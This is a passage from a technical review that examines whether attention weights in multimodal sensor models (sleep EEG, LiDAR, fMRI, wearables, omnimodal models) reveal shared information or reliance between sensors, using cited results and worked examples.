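The paper shows the final-layer matrices for three batches of training data. Pulse and skin-conductance tokens gave high weights to parts of the band-power block. EEG tokens also weighted that block heavily in every batch, though the cells with the highest weights changed from batch to batch. The paper concludes that the attention reveals "cross-modal contingencies that are inaccessible with manual feature alignment".

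Band power has 25 of the 33 columns, so about three in four bright cells would fall there by chance. The link between EEG and band power is also expected, because band power is a summary of the same EEG. Less expectedly, band-power queries consistently gave high weights to the first seven columns, which hold pulse, skin conductance and raw EEG and make up only 21% of the total. The paper gives no figures for this pattern, and three training batches are too few to establish it.

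Removing the cross-modal module lowered accuracy on this dataset from 87.4% to 70.7%, and replacing it with pairwise modules like those of Tsai and colleagues gave 82.1%. The module improves accuracy, but these comparisons do not identify which sensors share information, because each one changes the mechanism for all the sensors at once.

### Sleep signals and a second measure

Fang and colleagues went further by examining their sleep networks with a second measure in addition to attention rollout. They compared three networks with the same architecture. One learned sleep stages directly from the labels. They pretrained the other two on recordings from 1,646 of the 1,985 people by hiding 70% of the tokens and having the network reconstruct the missing signal. For one of these, the hidden 70% consisted of all the tokens from one sensor, chosen at random for each batch, and 60% of the remaining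 tokens (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6). When the removed sensor is the EEG, the network has to reconstruct its signal from the eyes, muscles and heart.

Fang and colleagues take the more even spread of attention in the pretrained networks as a sign that attention has become more cross-modal. The tendency to attend to tokens from around the same moment also appears in the weights of single layers, so rollout did not create it. Tokens from the same second receive the same position vector regardless of sensor, which could raise the scores between them. But the first network has those vectors too, so pretraining must have contributed. Alignment in time makes sense for reconstruction, since the best clue to a hidden second of EEG is probably what the other sensors recorded in that second.

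Rollout did not make clear what removing whole sensors during pretraining had changed. Yet the change mattered for performance, raising balanced accuracy from 0.734 to 0.744 for sleep stage and from 0.684 to 0.719 for age. Fang and colleagues therefore turned to relative source variance, a measure they took from Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023). It asks how much one unit of the network, meaning one of the 512 numbers in its embedding, varies when a single sensor's input varies. For EEG, they hold the other three inputs fixed, feed in different EEG samples, and compute

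SV_a(EEG) = Var[ f(X_EEG, x_EOG, x_EMG, x_ECG)_a ],

where f is the embedding averaged over tokens, a is the unit, X_EEG varies and the other inputs do not. Doing the same for each sensor gives four variances, and a softmax turns them into four shares. A unit that is equally sensitive to every sensor has a share of 0.25 for each.

| Network | Rollout map | Relative source variance |
|---|---|---|
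| Trained on sleep stages | Bands on EEG and EOG | Increasingly tuned to EEG in later layers |
| Pretrained with hidden tokens | More even, aligned in time | Increasingly tuned to EMG in later layers |
| Pretrained with hidden tokens and removed sensors | More even, aligned in time | About equal for all sensors in every layer |

The two measures partly agree for the first network, since both give EEG a leading place. They disagree for the second, whose attention is spread fairly evenly but whose units respond more and more to muscle activity (EMG). Fang and colleagues suggest that EMG is the hardest signal to reconstruct and so takes up more of the representation. Nobody could have predicted this growing response to EMG from the attention map. EMG is also still a weak guide to sleep stage, so a network's sensitivity to a signal does not show that the signal is useful.

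The softmax makes the third result harder to interpret. If a unit's variances for the four sensors are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, its shares are 0.55, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.12. If the unit's values were ten times smaller, the variances would be 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005, and every share would be within 0.003 of 0.25, even though the ratios between the variances would be the same. Shares near 0.25 can therefore mean either that a unit is balanced or just that its values vary little. The raw variances would distinguish these cases.

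The measure does not detect overlap either. If a unit averages two sensors, varying one while holding the other fixed produces the same variance whether the two normally carry identical or unrelated signals. The procedure also creates combinations that never occur in a sleeper, such as deep-sleep EEG with waking eye movements.

The accuracies are more informative about overlap. With labels from 500 people, a simple classifier scored 0.745 for sleep stage on top of the pretrained EEG network and 0.744 on top of the pretrained four-sensor network, so the other three sensors seem to add nothing. With labels from only 25 people, though, the EEG network scored 0.637 and the four-sensor network 0.688, so sensors that look redundant when labels are plentiful can still help when labels are scarce.

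### Ranking electrodes

Some researchers use attention to compare channels of one modality. In *Multi-View Spatial-Temporal Graph Convolutional Networks With Domain Generalization for Sleep Stage Classification*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2021) treated each EEG electrode as a node in a graph. A softmax-normalized matrix of weights between electrodes adjusts how much each one draws on the others. In all five sleep stages, the weights were highest for C3 and C4, on the middle of the scalp, and lowest for F3 and F4, near the front. Jia and colleagues infer that C3 and C4 may be the most informative channels, and suggest that the central position provides richer signals with less outside interference.

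Their ablations add parts of the network one at a time, including the attention mechanism, but do not remove electrodes. For comparison, Fang and colleagues used only one EEG channel, F3, measured against an electrode behind the ear, and by itself it predicted sleep stage better than any of their other sensors. An electrode that receives little attention can evidently still carry a lot of information. F3 may receive little attention because C3 provides much the same information, or because the network routes information through central electrodes for another reason. The weights are consistent with either explanation.

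Researchers often support such readings by arguing that they agree with physiology. Jia and colleagues note that their model gives most weight to the current 30-second window and less to its neighbours, as human scorers do, and *NAPS* (2025) similarly interprets a shift of attention towards the eye sensors in REM sleep. This agreement makes a reading plausible, but researchers who already know which sensor should matter are also more likely to accept a map that favours it.

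### Laser scans and turning cars

*TransFusionOdom* estimates a car's motion from LiDAR and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. It combines data from the two sensors at four successive stages, each with four attention heads. For one test drive, the paper takes the five tokens that each token attends to most, and counts how often at least three of those five come from the other sensor. The ranges below cover the four heads.

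| Stage | LiDAR tokens | Inertial tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1.2% | 0–1.5% |
| 2 | 5.7–12.7% | 22.3–33.2% |
| 3 | 35.6–45.7% | 15.6–23.6% |
| 4 | 60.7–76.7% | 63.5–80.3% |

The paper concludes that the network gradually learns cross-attention and combines information from both sensors by the last stage. Part of the increase has a simpler explanation. After each stage, the network adds the mixed output back into both streams, so the "inertial" tokens at stage 4 already contain LiDAR information. If the two sets of tokens were indistinguishable and equal in number, the count would be about 50% even without any preference for the other sensor, so only the excess above that level would suggest a preference.

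The paper also interprets individual maps. When the query came from a part of the inertial signal where the car was rotating slowly, attention spread almost evenly over the laser scan. When the car was rotating fast, attention concentrated on the road and the corners of buildings. The paper proposes that corners help more when the car turns. To verify this, it uses a corner of the scan as the query and finds that attention goes mainly to moments of fast rotation. This second map adds some evidence, because queries and keys use separate matrices and it could have come out differently, but it is still an attention map from the same network. Hiding the corners and measuring the error on bends would be a stronger test. The paper's ablations instead compare fusion methods, and show that attention does better than simpler methods when the network doesn't overfit.

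### Brain scans and images

The more recent *Perception Activator* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses attention to draw a conclusion about the brain signal. Xu and colleagues added functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, to a network that finds objects in photographs. The scans came from one person who had looked at the same photographs. Image tokens supply the queries and fMRI tokens supply the keys. The researchers averaged the attention weights over all image positions to get one score per fMRI token. They then averaged these scores over ten pictures of people and over ten of cats. The patterns were similar within each class but differed between the two, from which they infer that the fMRI representations contain category-specific information.

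The map would not show this even if it were true, because the category information could come entirely from the photographs. If the fMRI tokens were identical for every photograph, two pictures of cats would still generate similar queries, and therefore similar weights, while pictures of people would generate different queries and weights.

Xu and colleagues separately compared the network's performance with and without fMRI. Average precision, a score out of 100 for finding objects and locating them accurately, rose from 20.6 to 20.9 for boxes around objects with fMRI and fell from 19.3 to 18.8 for exact outlines. They argue that fMRI helps the network find more objects but not locate them more precisely. The effect is small for a signal described as rich in object information, although the photograph may already contain most of what the scan could add. Giving the network scans from the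 wrong photographs would show whether even this gain depends on the scans' content.

### Attention budgets in omnimodal models

Researchers have done similar analyses of large models that accept text, sound, images and video. In *C3PO*, Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark with two kinds of question. Some require a model to combine evidence from several modalities, and others contain a deliberate contradiction, such as a voice that blames a fall on the wrong object. For four open models, they averaged the attention weights over heads and generated tokens and summed them by modality. They left out video tokens because the matrices would not fit in memory.

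Three of the models gave roughly 87% to 95% of their attention to text, including formatting tokens. The fourth, Gemma-3n, gave about 73% to text, 15% to audio and 12% to images. Mukherjee and colleagues link this concentration to their finding that, across ten models, 86% to 95% of failures involved following one modality and ignoring the others.

The wrong answers are themselves evidence of which input the models rely on, but they don't closely match the shares of attention each input received. When the sound contradicts the scene, the researchers attribute 52% of wrong answers to dominance by audio and only 17% to dominance by text. The comparison is loose because these averages include models whose attention nobody measured. The researchers also recorded attention while the models described the sound and image, not while they answered the benchmark question.

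Mukherjee and colleagues also measured how evenly attention was spread over text, audio and images in the middle layers, using entropy, which here can range from 0 to 1.58 bits. Entropy was 0.05 to 0.17 bits higher for correct answers in five of six combinations of model and question type. They describe early concentration of attention as a precursor to failure, but a difficult example could also cause both the concentration and the mistake.

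The average attention budgets for contradictory and complementary inputs were nearly identical in all four models, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 means that two lists of shares are exactly proportional). Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the models resolve the conflict somewhere after attention. But cosine similarity hardly registers changes in the smaller shares. Budgets of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 for text, audio and images have a similarity of 0.999 with budgets of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, even though audio's share is 60% larger in the second set. The overall averages also hide shifts in opposite directions. Contradiction lowered audio's share by 2 to 5 percentage points on the simplest group of questions and raised it by 1 to 3 points on a more complex group.

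### Claims about location, reliance and overlap

Most of these inferences concern reliance, overlap or location (which moments, electrodes or parts of a scene the attention connects). Some papers move from one kind of claim to another without saying so. Two of them also make claims about information content, which is what a single signal reveals regardless of how the model uses it.

| Study | Inference from the map | Type of claim | Evidence beyond the map |
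|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues | Words connect to distant moments of video and audio | Location, extended to overlap | Accuracy of the whole model |
| *Husformer* | Sensors attend to relevant signals in one another | Location, extended to overlap | Accuracy without the cross-modal module |
| Fang and colleagues | EEG and EOG dominate after training on labels | Reliance | Source variance, single-sensor accuracy |
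| Fang and colleagues | Pretraining makes attention more cross-modal and time-aligned | Location | Single-layer weights for the alignment |
| Jia and colleagues | C3 and C4 are the most informative electrodes | Reliance, extended to information content | None for individual electrodes |
| *TransFusionOdom* | Building corners matter more in turns | Location, extended to reliance | A map in the opposite direction |
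| Xu and colleagues | Brain scans contain category information | Information content | Detection with and without scans |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Text dominates the other modalities | Reliance | Types of wrong answer |

Claims about location are the safest, provided they describe only where the attention weight goes. An attention matrix records this directly, at least in early layers or in designs like that of Tsai and colleagues, where each token still contains information from only one sensor.

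Only a few of the claims about reliance were checked independently. Source variance supports the claim that the first sleep network relies on EEG, and omnimodal models' wrong answers support the general claim that one modality dominates, though it isn't always text. Xu and colleagues' comparison tests whether the scans help, but not whether the tokens that receive the most attention do. Unusually, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues report attention weights alongside the effect of removing each modality from the complete model.

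None of the studies in the table compared its map with a measurement of overlap. Jia and colleagues came closest. To test how well their network learned connections between electrodes, they replaced the matrix of learned connections with a matrix of mutual information between the same electrodes. The learned matrix gave higher accuracy. They did not report whether the electrode pairs with the strongest learned connections also had the most mutual information.

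## Does high attention between two sensors mean that they carry the same information?

If attention weights tracked how much information two sensors share, nobody would need to measure that overlap separately. There is a reasonable argument that they should track it, because attention matches queries with keys by a learned kind of similarity. For example, an ECG electrode and an optical pulse sensor on a finger both respond to each heartbeat. If training leads the network to produce similar vectors for signals of the same event, a pulse token should give a large weight to the ECG token from the same second, and much less to a muscle signal unrelated to the heart.

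### Attention as a measure of similarity

Some papers interpret attention as a measure of correlation. *XicorAttention* (2025), on forecasting, interprets the dot product of a query and a key as a measure of cross-correlation. *GenHAR* (2026), on recognizing activities from motion sensors, describes each cell of its attention map as the correlation between two sensor channels, including the cells that pair a channel with itself. But a channel's correlation with itself is always 1, and a softmax weight can be 1 only if all the other weights in its row are 0. The zeros in the map are cells that the model's masking blocked, so they do not show that the channels are unrelated.

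Direct comparisons of attention with signal similarity offer some support. *VCformer* (2024) compares pre-softmax attention scores between exchange-rate series with the ordinary correlations between the same series. The first layer's scores look more like the correlations in the input, and the last layer's look more like those in the period to be forecast. The comparison is by eye, and a resemblance is more likely because the model's attention is designed to combine correlations at different time lags. *Gated Transformer Networks for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2021) compares attention between channels with a distance between their signals, and concludes that attention picks out similar sequences. For attention between time steps, it calls the effect of similarity "not that obvious".

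How well attention scores reflect dependencies also depends on the network's depth. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) tried to recover the dependencies between time series from attention scores, which worked much better in one-layer networks than in deep ones, where the scores revealed little. Attention weights can miss even a known dependency. *Why Attention Fails* (2025) trained a forecasting model on artificial series made of a sine wave, events that followed fixed rules, and noise. Attention failed to capture the dependencies between segments, which the paper attributes to poorly organized internal representations.

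A stripped-down model makes it clear when the argument holds. Suppose each token is a single number, x from sensor A and y from sensor B, and the learned query and key matrices reduce to one multiplier, m. The score is then mxy, and its average over many recordings is

m × [Cov(x, y) + mean(x) × mean(y)].

The covariance part supports the argument. If m is 1 and both means are zero, two sensors that rise and fall together have a positive average score, while two unrelated sensors have an average score of zero. With vectors instead of single numbers, the average score still has one part that depends on covariances and one that depends on means.

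The part of the average score that depends on the means does not measure overlap. Two independent sensors whose tokens both average 2 have an average score of 4, while two perfectly correlated sensors with zero means and a variance of 1 have an average score of 1. In the sleep model of Fang and colleagues, every token includes a fixed vector for its modality, which shifts the means. The network could therefore learn to give EOG queries high scores with EEG keys in general, regardless of what the two signals contain on a given night.

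Covariance is also an incomplete measure of shared information. If y is always −x, each sensor determines the other, but their average score is negative unless m is also negative. Training can produce a negative m, and *PSformer* (2024), another forecasting paper, reports high attention between two channels when both change sharply in opposite directions. If y is x² and x is distributed symmetrically around zero, the covariance is zero although x determines y. *XicorAttention* makes this objection to standard attention. A network can avoid this problem if its earlier layers compute something like x² before the comparison, but they won't necessarily do so.

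Theoretical results are firmer when the training objective itself involves shared information. *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (2025) studies how attention can learn to represent the network of dependencies behind a dataset when a form of mutual information guides training. A model trained to label sleep stages is instead rewarded for correct labels, so its attention between sensors changes only to the extent that it affects the model's predictions.

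### Identical sensors

Suppose a network receives two copies of the same signal. Both tokens have the value vector v, and a query gives weight a to one copy and 1 − a to the other. The output is

av + (1 − a)v = v

for every a, so weights of 0.99 and 0.01 have the same effect as 0.5 and 0.5. A small change in a leaves the output unchanged, so the prediction error gives training no reason to favour either split. The keys may still differ, for instance because each copy has its own modality vector, and the split then depends on the network's random starting values and on whatever else shapes the keys. If the query comes from the first copy, its weight on the second could be anything between 0 and 1, although the two copies share all their information.

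Adding a different sensor constrains the total weight on the two copies but not how that weight is split between them. If the best output requires a weight of 0.4 on the added sensor, the copies' weights must sum to 0.6, but they could be 0.59 and 0.01 or 0.3 and 0.3. A reader who saw a map with the first split might conclude that one copy is useless.

Real sensors are never exact copies. If each adds independent noise of variance σ² to the same signal, an average with weights a and 1 − a has noise variance [a² + (1 − a)²]σ². This is 0.98σ² for weights of 0.99 and 0.01, but only 0.5σ² for equal weights. Training therefore tends to push the weights toward an even split, though only weakly if noise isn't what limits prediction accuracy.

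Even when training finds this best split, the weights do not measure overlap. Suppose the signal is Gaussian with a variance of 1. The mutual information between the sensors is 1.26 bits if both have a noise variance of 0.1, and 0.006 bits if both have a noise variance of 10. The best weights are 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases, because they depend on how noisy each sensor is relative to the other.

*AnySleep* gives a real example of sensors that can largely replace one another. With a single channel, either an eye sensor or an electrode at the front, middle or back of the head, its macro F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that averages over the sleep stages) was at least 0.710. The best pair of channels reached 0.760, and seven channels reached 0.771. The researchers trained the model three times and averaged the weights that the model's 13 attention modules gave to one eye channel and three EEG channels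 over 614 recordings. The attention patterns differed between runs, although the three models performed about equally well.

We would expect this from the argument about identical sensors, but it is weaker evidence than changing the weights inside one trained model, because the rest of the network also differed between runs. Averaged over all 13 modules, however, the four channels had similar weights in every run. A map of one module would therefore have depended heavily on the training run, and a map of the overall average would have hidden the differences.

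### Sensors that are useful only together

Attention can also be high between sensors that share nothing. In the exclusive-or example, each sensor provides an independent bit, and the target depends on whether the bits agree. Suppose the bits are +1 or −1, and the network makes its prediction from sensor A's output token alone. That token starts as x_A and gives weight w to sensor B and 1 − w to itself. If the value vectors are simply the bits, adding the result to the token's old content gives

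x_A + (1 − w)x_A + w x_B = (2 − w)x_A + w x_B.

The output is 2 or −2 when the bits agree and has size 2 − 2w when they differ. The later layers have to distinguish the two sizes, which is impossible if w is 0 and becomes easier as w rises. The table compares this case with a pair of identical sensors.

| Weight on sensor B | Identical sensors: size of output | Independent bits, agreeing | Independent bits, differing |
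|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 2 | 0.02 |

Training on this target therefore favours a high weight between two sensors whose mutual information is zero. If sensors A and B are identical, the weight between them makes no difference, because A's token already contains everything that B could add. If a third sensor carries new information, attention to B is even harmful, because the weights must add up to 1 and less is left for the third sensor. In a network of this kind, a bright cell between two sensors could mean that they complement each other.

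Hiding one of the signals reverses the situation. If sensor A's token starts empty and the network has to reconstruct x_A, the output is just w x_B. Attention to B is now necessary if B is a copy of A and useless if B is independent of A. So a network trained to reconstruct hidden signals, like the pretrained sleep models of Fang and colleagues, is a better candidate for showing overlap than one trained on labels. But if B and C are both copies of A, the split of attention between them is again arbitrary, so low attention to one of them would still not rule out overlap.

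Low attention does not rule out complementary information either, because a network may never learn to combine its sensors. *SynIB* (2026) trained networks on an exclusive-or of one bit from each of two modalities. One modality also contained a shortcut, a feature that correlated with the correct label during training but was absent in testing. When the shortcut was strong enough, an ordinary fusion network relied on it instead of the relation between the bits, and did no better than chance in testing. In another experiment with several kinds of examples, the ordinary network scored 50% on those that required both modalities, while a network trained with the paper's method scored 89%.

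The training objective influences which kind of information a network learns. *SynCo* (2026) uses pairs of images in which the texture of one and the colour of the other follow a fixed matching of ten textures to ten colours. Training only to align the two modalities gave 100% accuracy on shared information but 50%, the level of chance, on information that requires both modalities. Adding a separate objective for each modality raised accuracy on unique information from 11.6% to 86.9%, but accuracy on information that requires both stayed at 50%. These figures describe the learned representations, not the attention weights, but they suggest that shared information is more likely to explain cross-modal attention in a network trained by alignment than in one trained on labels.

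### Attention has a direction

Attention weights also aren't symmetric, as mutual information is. One cause is that queries and keys use different matrices, so swapping the two tokens changes the score. But the weights can differ even when the scores don't. Suppose the score between sensors A and B is 2 in both directions. A scores 0 with itself and with a third sensor, C, while B scores 0 with itself and 3 with C. After the softmax, A gives B a weight of 0.79, but B gives A only 0.26 because most of B's attention goes to C.

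Shared information can make up different fractions of two signals, so a table that measures overlap can be asymmetric. If A is one random bit and B consists of that bit and another, independent one, they share 1 bit, which is all of A's information and half of B's. However, nothing in the softmax or in training on labels makes the attention weights approximate these fractions, and in the earlier example the difference came entirely from C. Averaging the two directions, which gives 0.52, makes the table symmetric but doesn't make it a measure of overlap.

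Asymmetry makes more sense if attention represents a transfer of useful content. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multiscale Temporal–Spectral–Spatial EEG Learning* that the useful content one modality can take from another may differ from what it can give back, and that a feature transferred through cross-modal attention "is not necessarily shared in its statistical form". For example, muscle activity and brain activity can each help predict an emotion without being interchangeable.

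Their network for recognizing emotions reflects this distinction. One branch uses cross-attention in both directions to exchange complementary information, with a learned gate that limits how much each modality takes in. Another branch learns what the modalities share by bringing together representations of signals recorded at the same time and pushing apart those of unmatched signals. The network classified emotions as positive or negative with 96.2% accuracy on one dataset. This result supports the design as a whole but doesn't show that each branch holds the intended kind of information. The test split each person's recordings at random, so neighbouring one-second windows could end up in both the training and test data and make the task easier.

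### Claims about redundancy in wearable sensors

Other recent papers describe attention between sensors as a way of handling redundancy. In *SPECTRA*, Gurung, Ray and colleagues (2026) present a small network that recognizes activities such as walking from motion sensors in phones and wearables. At each moment, its channels attend to one another, and the network multiplies the result by a learned number, γ, and adds it to the original features. They write that this step highlights informative channels "while suppressing redundancy", and they attribute the redundancy to correlated axes and sensors. Elsewhere they call the axes "correlated but not redundant".

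An attention step of this form can increase overlap between channels. For example, if two independent channels each have a variance of 1, the attention weights are equal, γ is 1, and the values equal the inputs, then the outputs are 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂. Their correlation is 0.6, up from 0 for the inputs. A negative γ or a different value matrix could instead reduce the correlation between channels. Measuring the channels' dependence before and after the step would show which happens in the trained network.

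Gurung and colleagues measured accuracy, speed, memory and energy use instead. They also trained versions without channel attention and versions that applied attention over time. The table gives macro F1 (%) for each of their five datasets.

| Dataset | Channel attention | No channel attention | Attention over time instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| WISDM | 83.6 | 83.3 | 82.9 |
| USC-HAD | 71.2 | 65.9 | 69.3 |
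| UCI HAR | 94.8 | 94.7 | 95.0 |
| DSADS | 87.6 | 85.7 | 86.9 |
| PAMAP2 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 74.4 |

The results show a drop of 5.3 points on USC-HAD, although the paper's text gives the largest drop as 3.0 points, on PAMAP2. On WISDM and UCI HAR, the drop is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, so channel attention seems to help on only three of the five datasets. On those three, attention over time recovers 63% to 80% of the loss, so much of the benefit may not depend on relations between channels. The rest could come from averaging out noise in redundant channels or from combining complementary ones, and the accuracies aren't enough to tell which.

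*HeteroWear* (Mohammadpour and Shaeri, 2026) describes a model that first processes each wearable sensor separately and then applies attention across sensors. The paper claims that this second stage learns relationships that include redundancy between phone and watch accelerometers. Mohammadpour and Shaeri tested the model with half of the sensor channels removed at random, which provides more relevant evidence than an ordinary accuracy score. Averaged over five datasets, the pretrained model kept 73.8% of its macro F1, compared with 64.1% for the same architecture without pretraining. A model can keep its accuracy after losing channels only if the remaining ones are informative enough, so this result suggests that the channels carry some redundant information about the activity.

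The model's robustness doesn't show that attention detected redundancy between the sensors. On the dataset where Mohammadpour and Shaeri tested each part of the pretraining, the model kept 76.0% of its score without pretraining, 73.9% after learning to reconstruct hidden pieces of the signals, and 84.0% after the full procedure. All three versions had the same attention layers and received the same sensors, so the overlap between the sensors was constant, but the model's ability to exploit it changed. Removing whole sensors during pretraining improved robustness the most.

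Random removal is also weak evidence about any particular pair of sensors. Mohammadpour and Shaeri tested a phone-trained classifier on watch data, and pretraining raised macro F1 from 0.491 to 0.556. This shows that an activity such as walking produces similar patterns on both devices. Two strangers walking in different cities also produce similar patterns, but you can't infer one person's exact movements from the other's. Testing whether the phone and watch are redundant would require comparing predictions from the phone alone, the watch alone and both together.

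### Evidence that attention can track information

Two studies provide better evidence for a link between attention and information, though neither measures attention between sensors. Yuan, Zhao and Meng (2026), in *Visual-Redundancy-Controlled Parallel Decoding for Diffusion-Based Multimodal Large Language Models*, worked with a model that describes images by filling in several missing words at a time. Their aim was to avoid filling in words together when those words depend on the same part of the image. For each word, they took the last layer's attention to the N pieces of the image, subtracted the uniform value 1/N, set negative results to zero, and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. With q_i(u) for the resulting weight of word i on piece u, the overlap between two words is

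o_ij = Σ_u √(q_i(u) q_j(u)),

which is 0 if they attend to no common piece and 1 if their weights are identical.

To validate this measure, Yuan and colleagues used photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the objects named in a caption. In each of 307 images, they chose two phrases with largely separate boxes and hid two words from each phrase. They analysed the 510 word pairs for which the model predicted both words correctly. The measured overlap averaged 0.148 higher for words from the same phrase than for words from different phrases, and its rank correlation with box overlap was 0.484.

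When the model was given an unrelated image with the same caption, the difference fell to 0.073 and the correlation to 0.343. About half of the difference therefore came from the image's content, and the rest from factors such as how close together the words were. Researchers could run the same kind of control on sensors by pairing one person's EEG with another person's eye signal. Any attention pattern that remained after the swap could not be evidence that the original two signals shared information.

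The measure compares two rows of an attention matrix, whereas sensor papers usually interpret individual cells, which show how much one token attends to another. If one word has weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on two pieces of an image and another word has weights of 0.2 and 0.8 on the same pieces, their overlap is 0.8 even if the words give each other no attention. The equivalent for sensors would be to compare which parts of a third signal the EEG and EOG queries attend to. This comparison would fail on a map with strong vertical bands, because nearly identical rows make every pair of sensors appear to overlap almost completely.

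Attending to the same place also does not mean extracting the same information, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their examples, the answer was a time in a table, 9:25 A.M. The hour and the minutes came from the same cell but were different facts. When their method discouraged filling them in together, the model wrote "9:2:50 PM" and chose the wrong answer. Two sensors could likewise attend to the same second of a third signal but extract different information from it.

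In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) compared attention with mutual information in text models. These models turn each word into a hidden vector and base their output on an attention-weighted average of the vectors. The researchers grouped the vectors by attention rank, so that one group contained the most-attended vector from every text, the next group the second most-attended, and so on. For each group, they estimated the mutual information between the vectors and the model's output, then checked whether groups with more attention also had more mutual information.

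The answer depended on the type of attention. The average rank correlation, weighted towards the top ranks, was 0.80 for additive attention, which computes scores with a small neural network, and 0.74 for a deeper version of it. It was only 0.45 for dot-product attention, which is the closest of these to the attention in most sensor models. When the researchers held the attention weights constant and trained the rest of the network, the correlation for additive attention fell on all eleven datasets, which suggests that additive attention learns to find informative vectors. The ranking was unreliable when the weights were close together, as they often are in averaged sensor maps.

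This makes it plausible that some models attend more to sensors that are more informative about the model's output. It does not show that attention measures overlap, because Wen and colleagues measured the information between each vector and the output, not between two inputs. Even a map that tracked this information perfectly could not distinguish redundant sensors from complementary ones. Two sensors that copy the same target bit would look the same on the map as two that each report a different bit of a two-bit target, because each sensor provides 1 bit in either case. In the exclusive-or example, the map would give no weight to either sensor, even though the model needs both.

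## Does a model rely more on the sensors it attends to more?

Attention might still show which sensors a model uses, even if it can't measure overlap. Researchers can check this by removing or corrupting a sensor and comparing the effect with the attention weights. Four recent studies allow some version of this comparison, and their results conflict.

### Weights and the effect of removing a sensor

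Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues made the most direct comparison by testing BioSync, their model of cognitive decline, on simulated people. Each person has 22 summary features: six each for heart rate variability, brain activity and wrist movement, and four for speech. The model, which has only 1,119 parameters, turns each group of features into one token of eight numbers. A summary token then gathers content from the four sensor tokens through a single attention block. In parallel, a linear path weights all 22 features as logistic regression would, and the model adds the two results.

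Because the researchers wrote the simulator, they knew how informative each sensor was. In the simplest version, every feature is a multiple of one hidden severity value plus noise. Six other versions change this, for example by giving each sensor its own hidden cause or by making speech pure noise. The researchers generated eight datasets of 360 people for each version. After training, they replaced one sensor's features with their training average and recorded the drop in AUC.

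Across the seven versions, the average weight on each sensor stayed between 0.249 and 0.251, almost exactly the uniform value of 0.25. The effect of removing a sensor varied much more, from a 0.041 drop in AUC to a 0.002 rise. When speech was pure noise, it still received a weight of 0.250. Removing it raised AUC by 0.002, whereas removing any other sensor lowered it by at least 0.026.

The researchers also ranked the four sensors by attention and by removal effect. The correlation between the two rankings averaged +0.07 and ranged from −0.32 to +0.32 across the seven versions. These results look much like chance, because correlations between random rankings of four items have a standard deviation of 0.58, or 0.20 after averaging over eight datasets. The results rule out a strong relation in this model but not a weak one. The removal effects are also noisy with so few people, and their rank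 correlation with the sensors' true signal-to-noise ratios averaged only +0.37.

The linear path makes the result harder to generalize, because the attention path accounted for only 11% to 29% of the variance in the model's output across these seven versions. When the researchers removed the same sensors from plain logistic regression, which has no attention, the losses were nearly the same. The experiment therefore compared attention mostly with reliance that arose outside the attention path.

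The table shows the version with uninformative speech and the simulation that resembles exclusive-or, with 1,440 people. In the simulation that resembles exclusive-or, the outcome is whether a heart variable and a brain variable have the same sign, and the movement and speech features each give a weak direct signal of it.

| | Heart | Brain | Movement | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech is noise: attention weight | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
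| AUC lost by BioSync on removal | 0.037 | 0.026 | 0.027 | −0.002 |
| AUC lost by logistic regression | 0.035 | 0.027 | 0.028 | −0.004 |
| Heart and brain interact: attention weight | 0.255 | 0.254 | 0.245 | 0.246 |
| AUC lost by BioSync on removal | 0.069 | 0.068 | 0.045 | 0.028 |
| AUC lost by logistic regression | −0.001 | −0.001 | 0.115 | 0.065 |

Logistic regression can't use the relation between heart and brain, so removing either sensor doesn't reduce its performance. BioSync can use that relation, but only through the attention path, which now accounts for about half of the output's variance. The rank correlation between a sensor's attention weight and the loss from removing it rises to +0.70, or +0.40 with 360 people. Even here, the weights are a poor guide to the size of the effects. The heart sensor's weight is 4% higher than the movement sensor's, but removing the heart sensor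 causes a 53% larger loss. The four weights are so close that their cells would look the same on most colour scales.

Attention should better reflect which sensors a model relies on when the model has no bypass. *NAPS* describes such a model for sleep staging. Pretrained networks first process each channel separately, and further layers combine their outputs within each modality. A fusion layer then takes a weighted average of all the resulting streams, and the classifier receives only this average. Because the earlier layers keep the modalities separate, the weight on an EEG stream applies only to information from EEG.

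The paper calls these weights a transparent measure of the model's reliance on each channel and modality. Over 424 test recordings, EEG's average share of the weight rose from 0.563 in wakefulness to 0.639 in deep sleep. In REM sleep, EOG had a larger share than EEG (0.485 against 0.449). EMG's share never exceeded 0.088. Part of EEG's lead comes from having more streams, since in wakefulness the average EEG stream and the average EOG stream both had a weight of 0.035.

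The paper also reports how well the system performs with every combination of sensors, so readers can compare results with and without a given sensor on the same data. It gives these results for two versions of the system, one that combines predicted stage probabilities and one that combines internal representations.

| | EEG | EOG | EMG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention share, deep sleep | 0.639 | 0.273 | 0.088 |
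| Attention share, REM sleep | 0.449 | 0.485 | 0.066 |
| Macro F1 lost without the sensor, predictions | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Macro F1 lost, representations | 0.022 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| F1 for REM sleep lost, predictions | 0.010 | 0.003 | −0.001 |
| F1 for REM sleep lost, representations | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.000 |

EEG ranks highest overall and EMG lowest, both by attention and by how much performance drops when each sensor is removed. The match is less clear in REM sleep, where removing EEG hurts the version that combines predictions more than removing EOG does, while removing either one hurts the other version about equally. Differences of a few thousandths are too small to settle the ranking.

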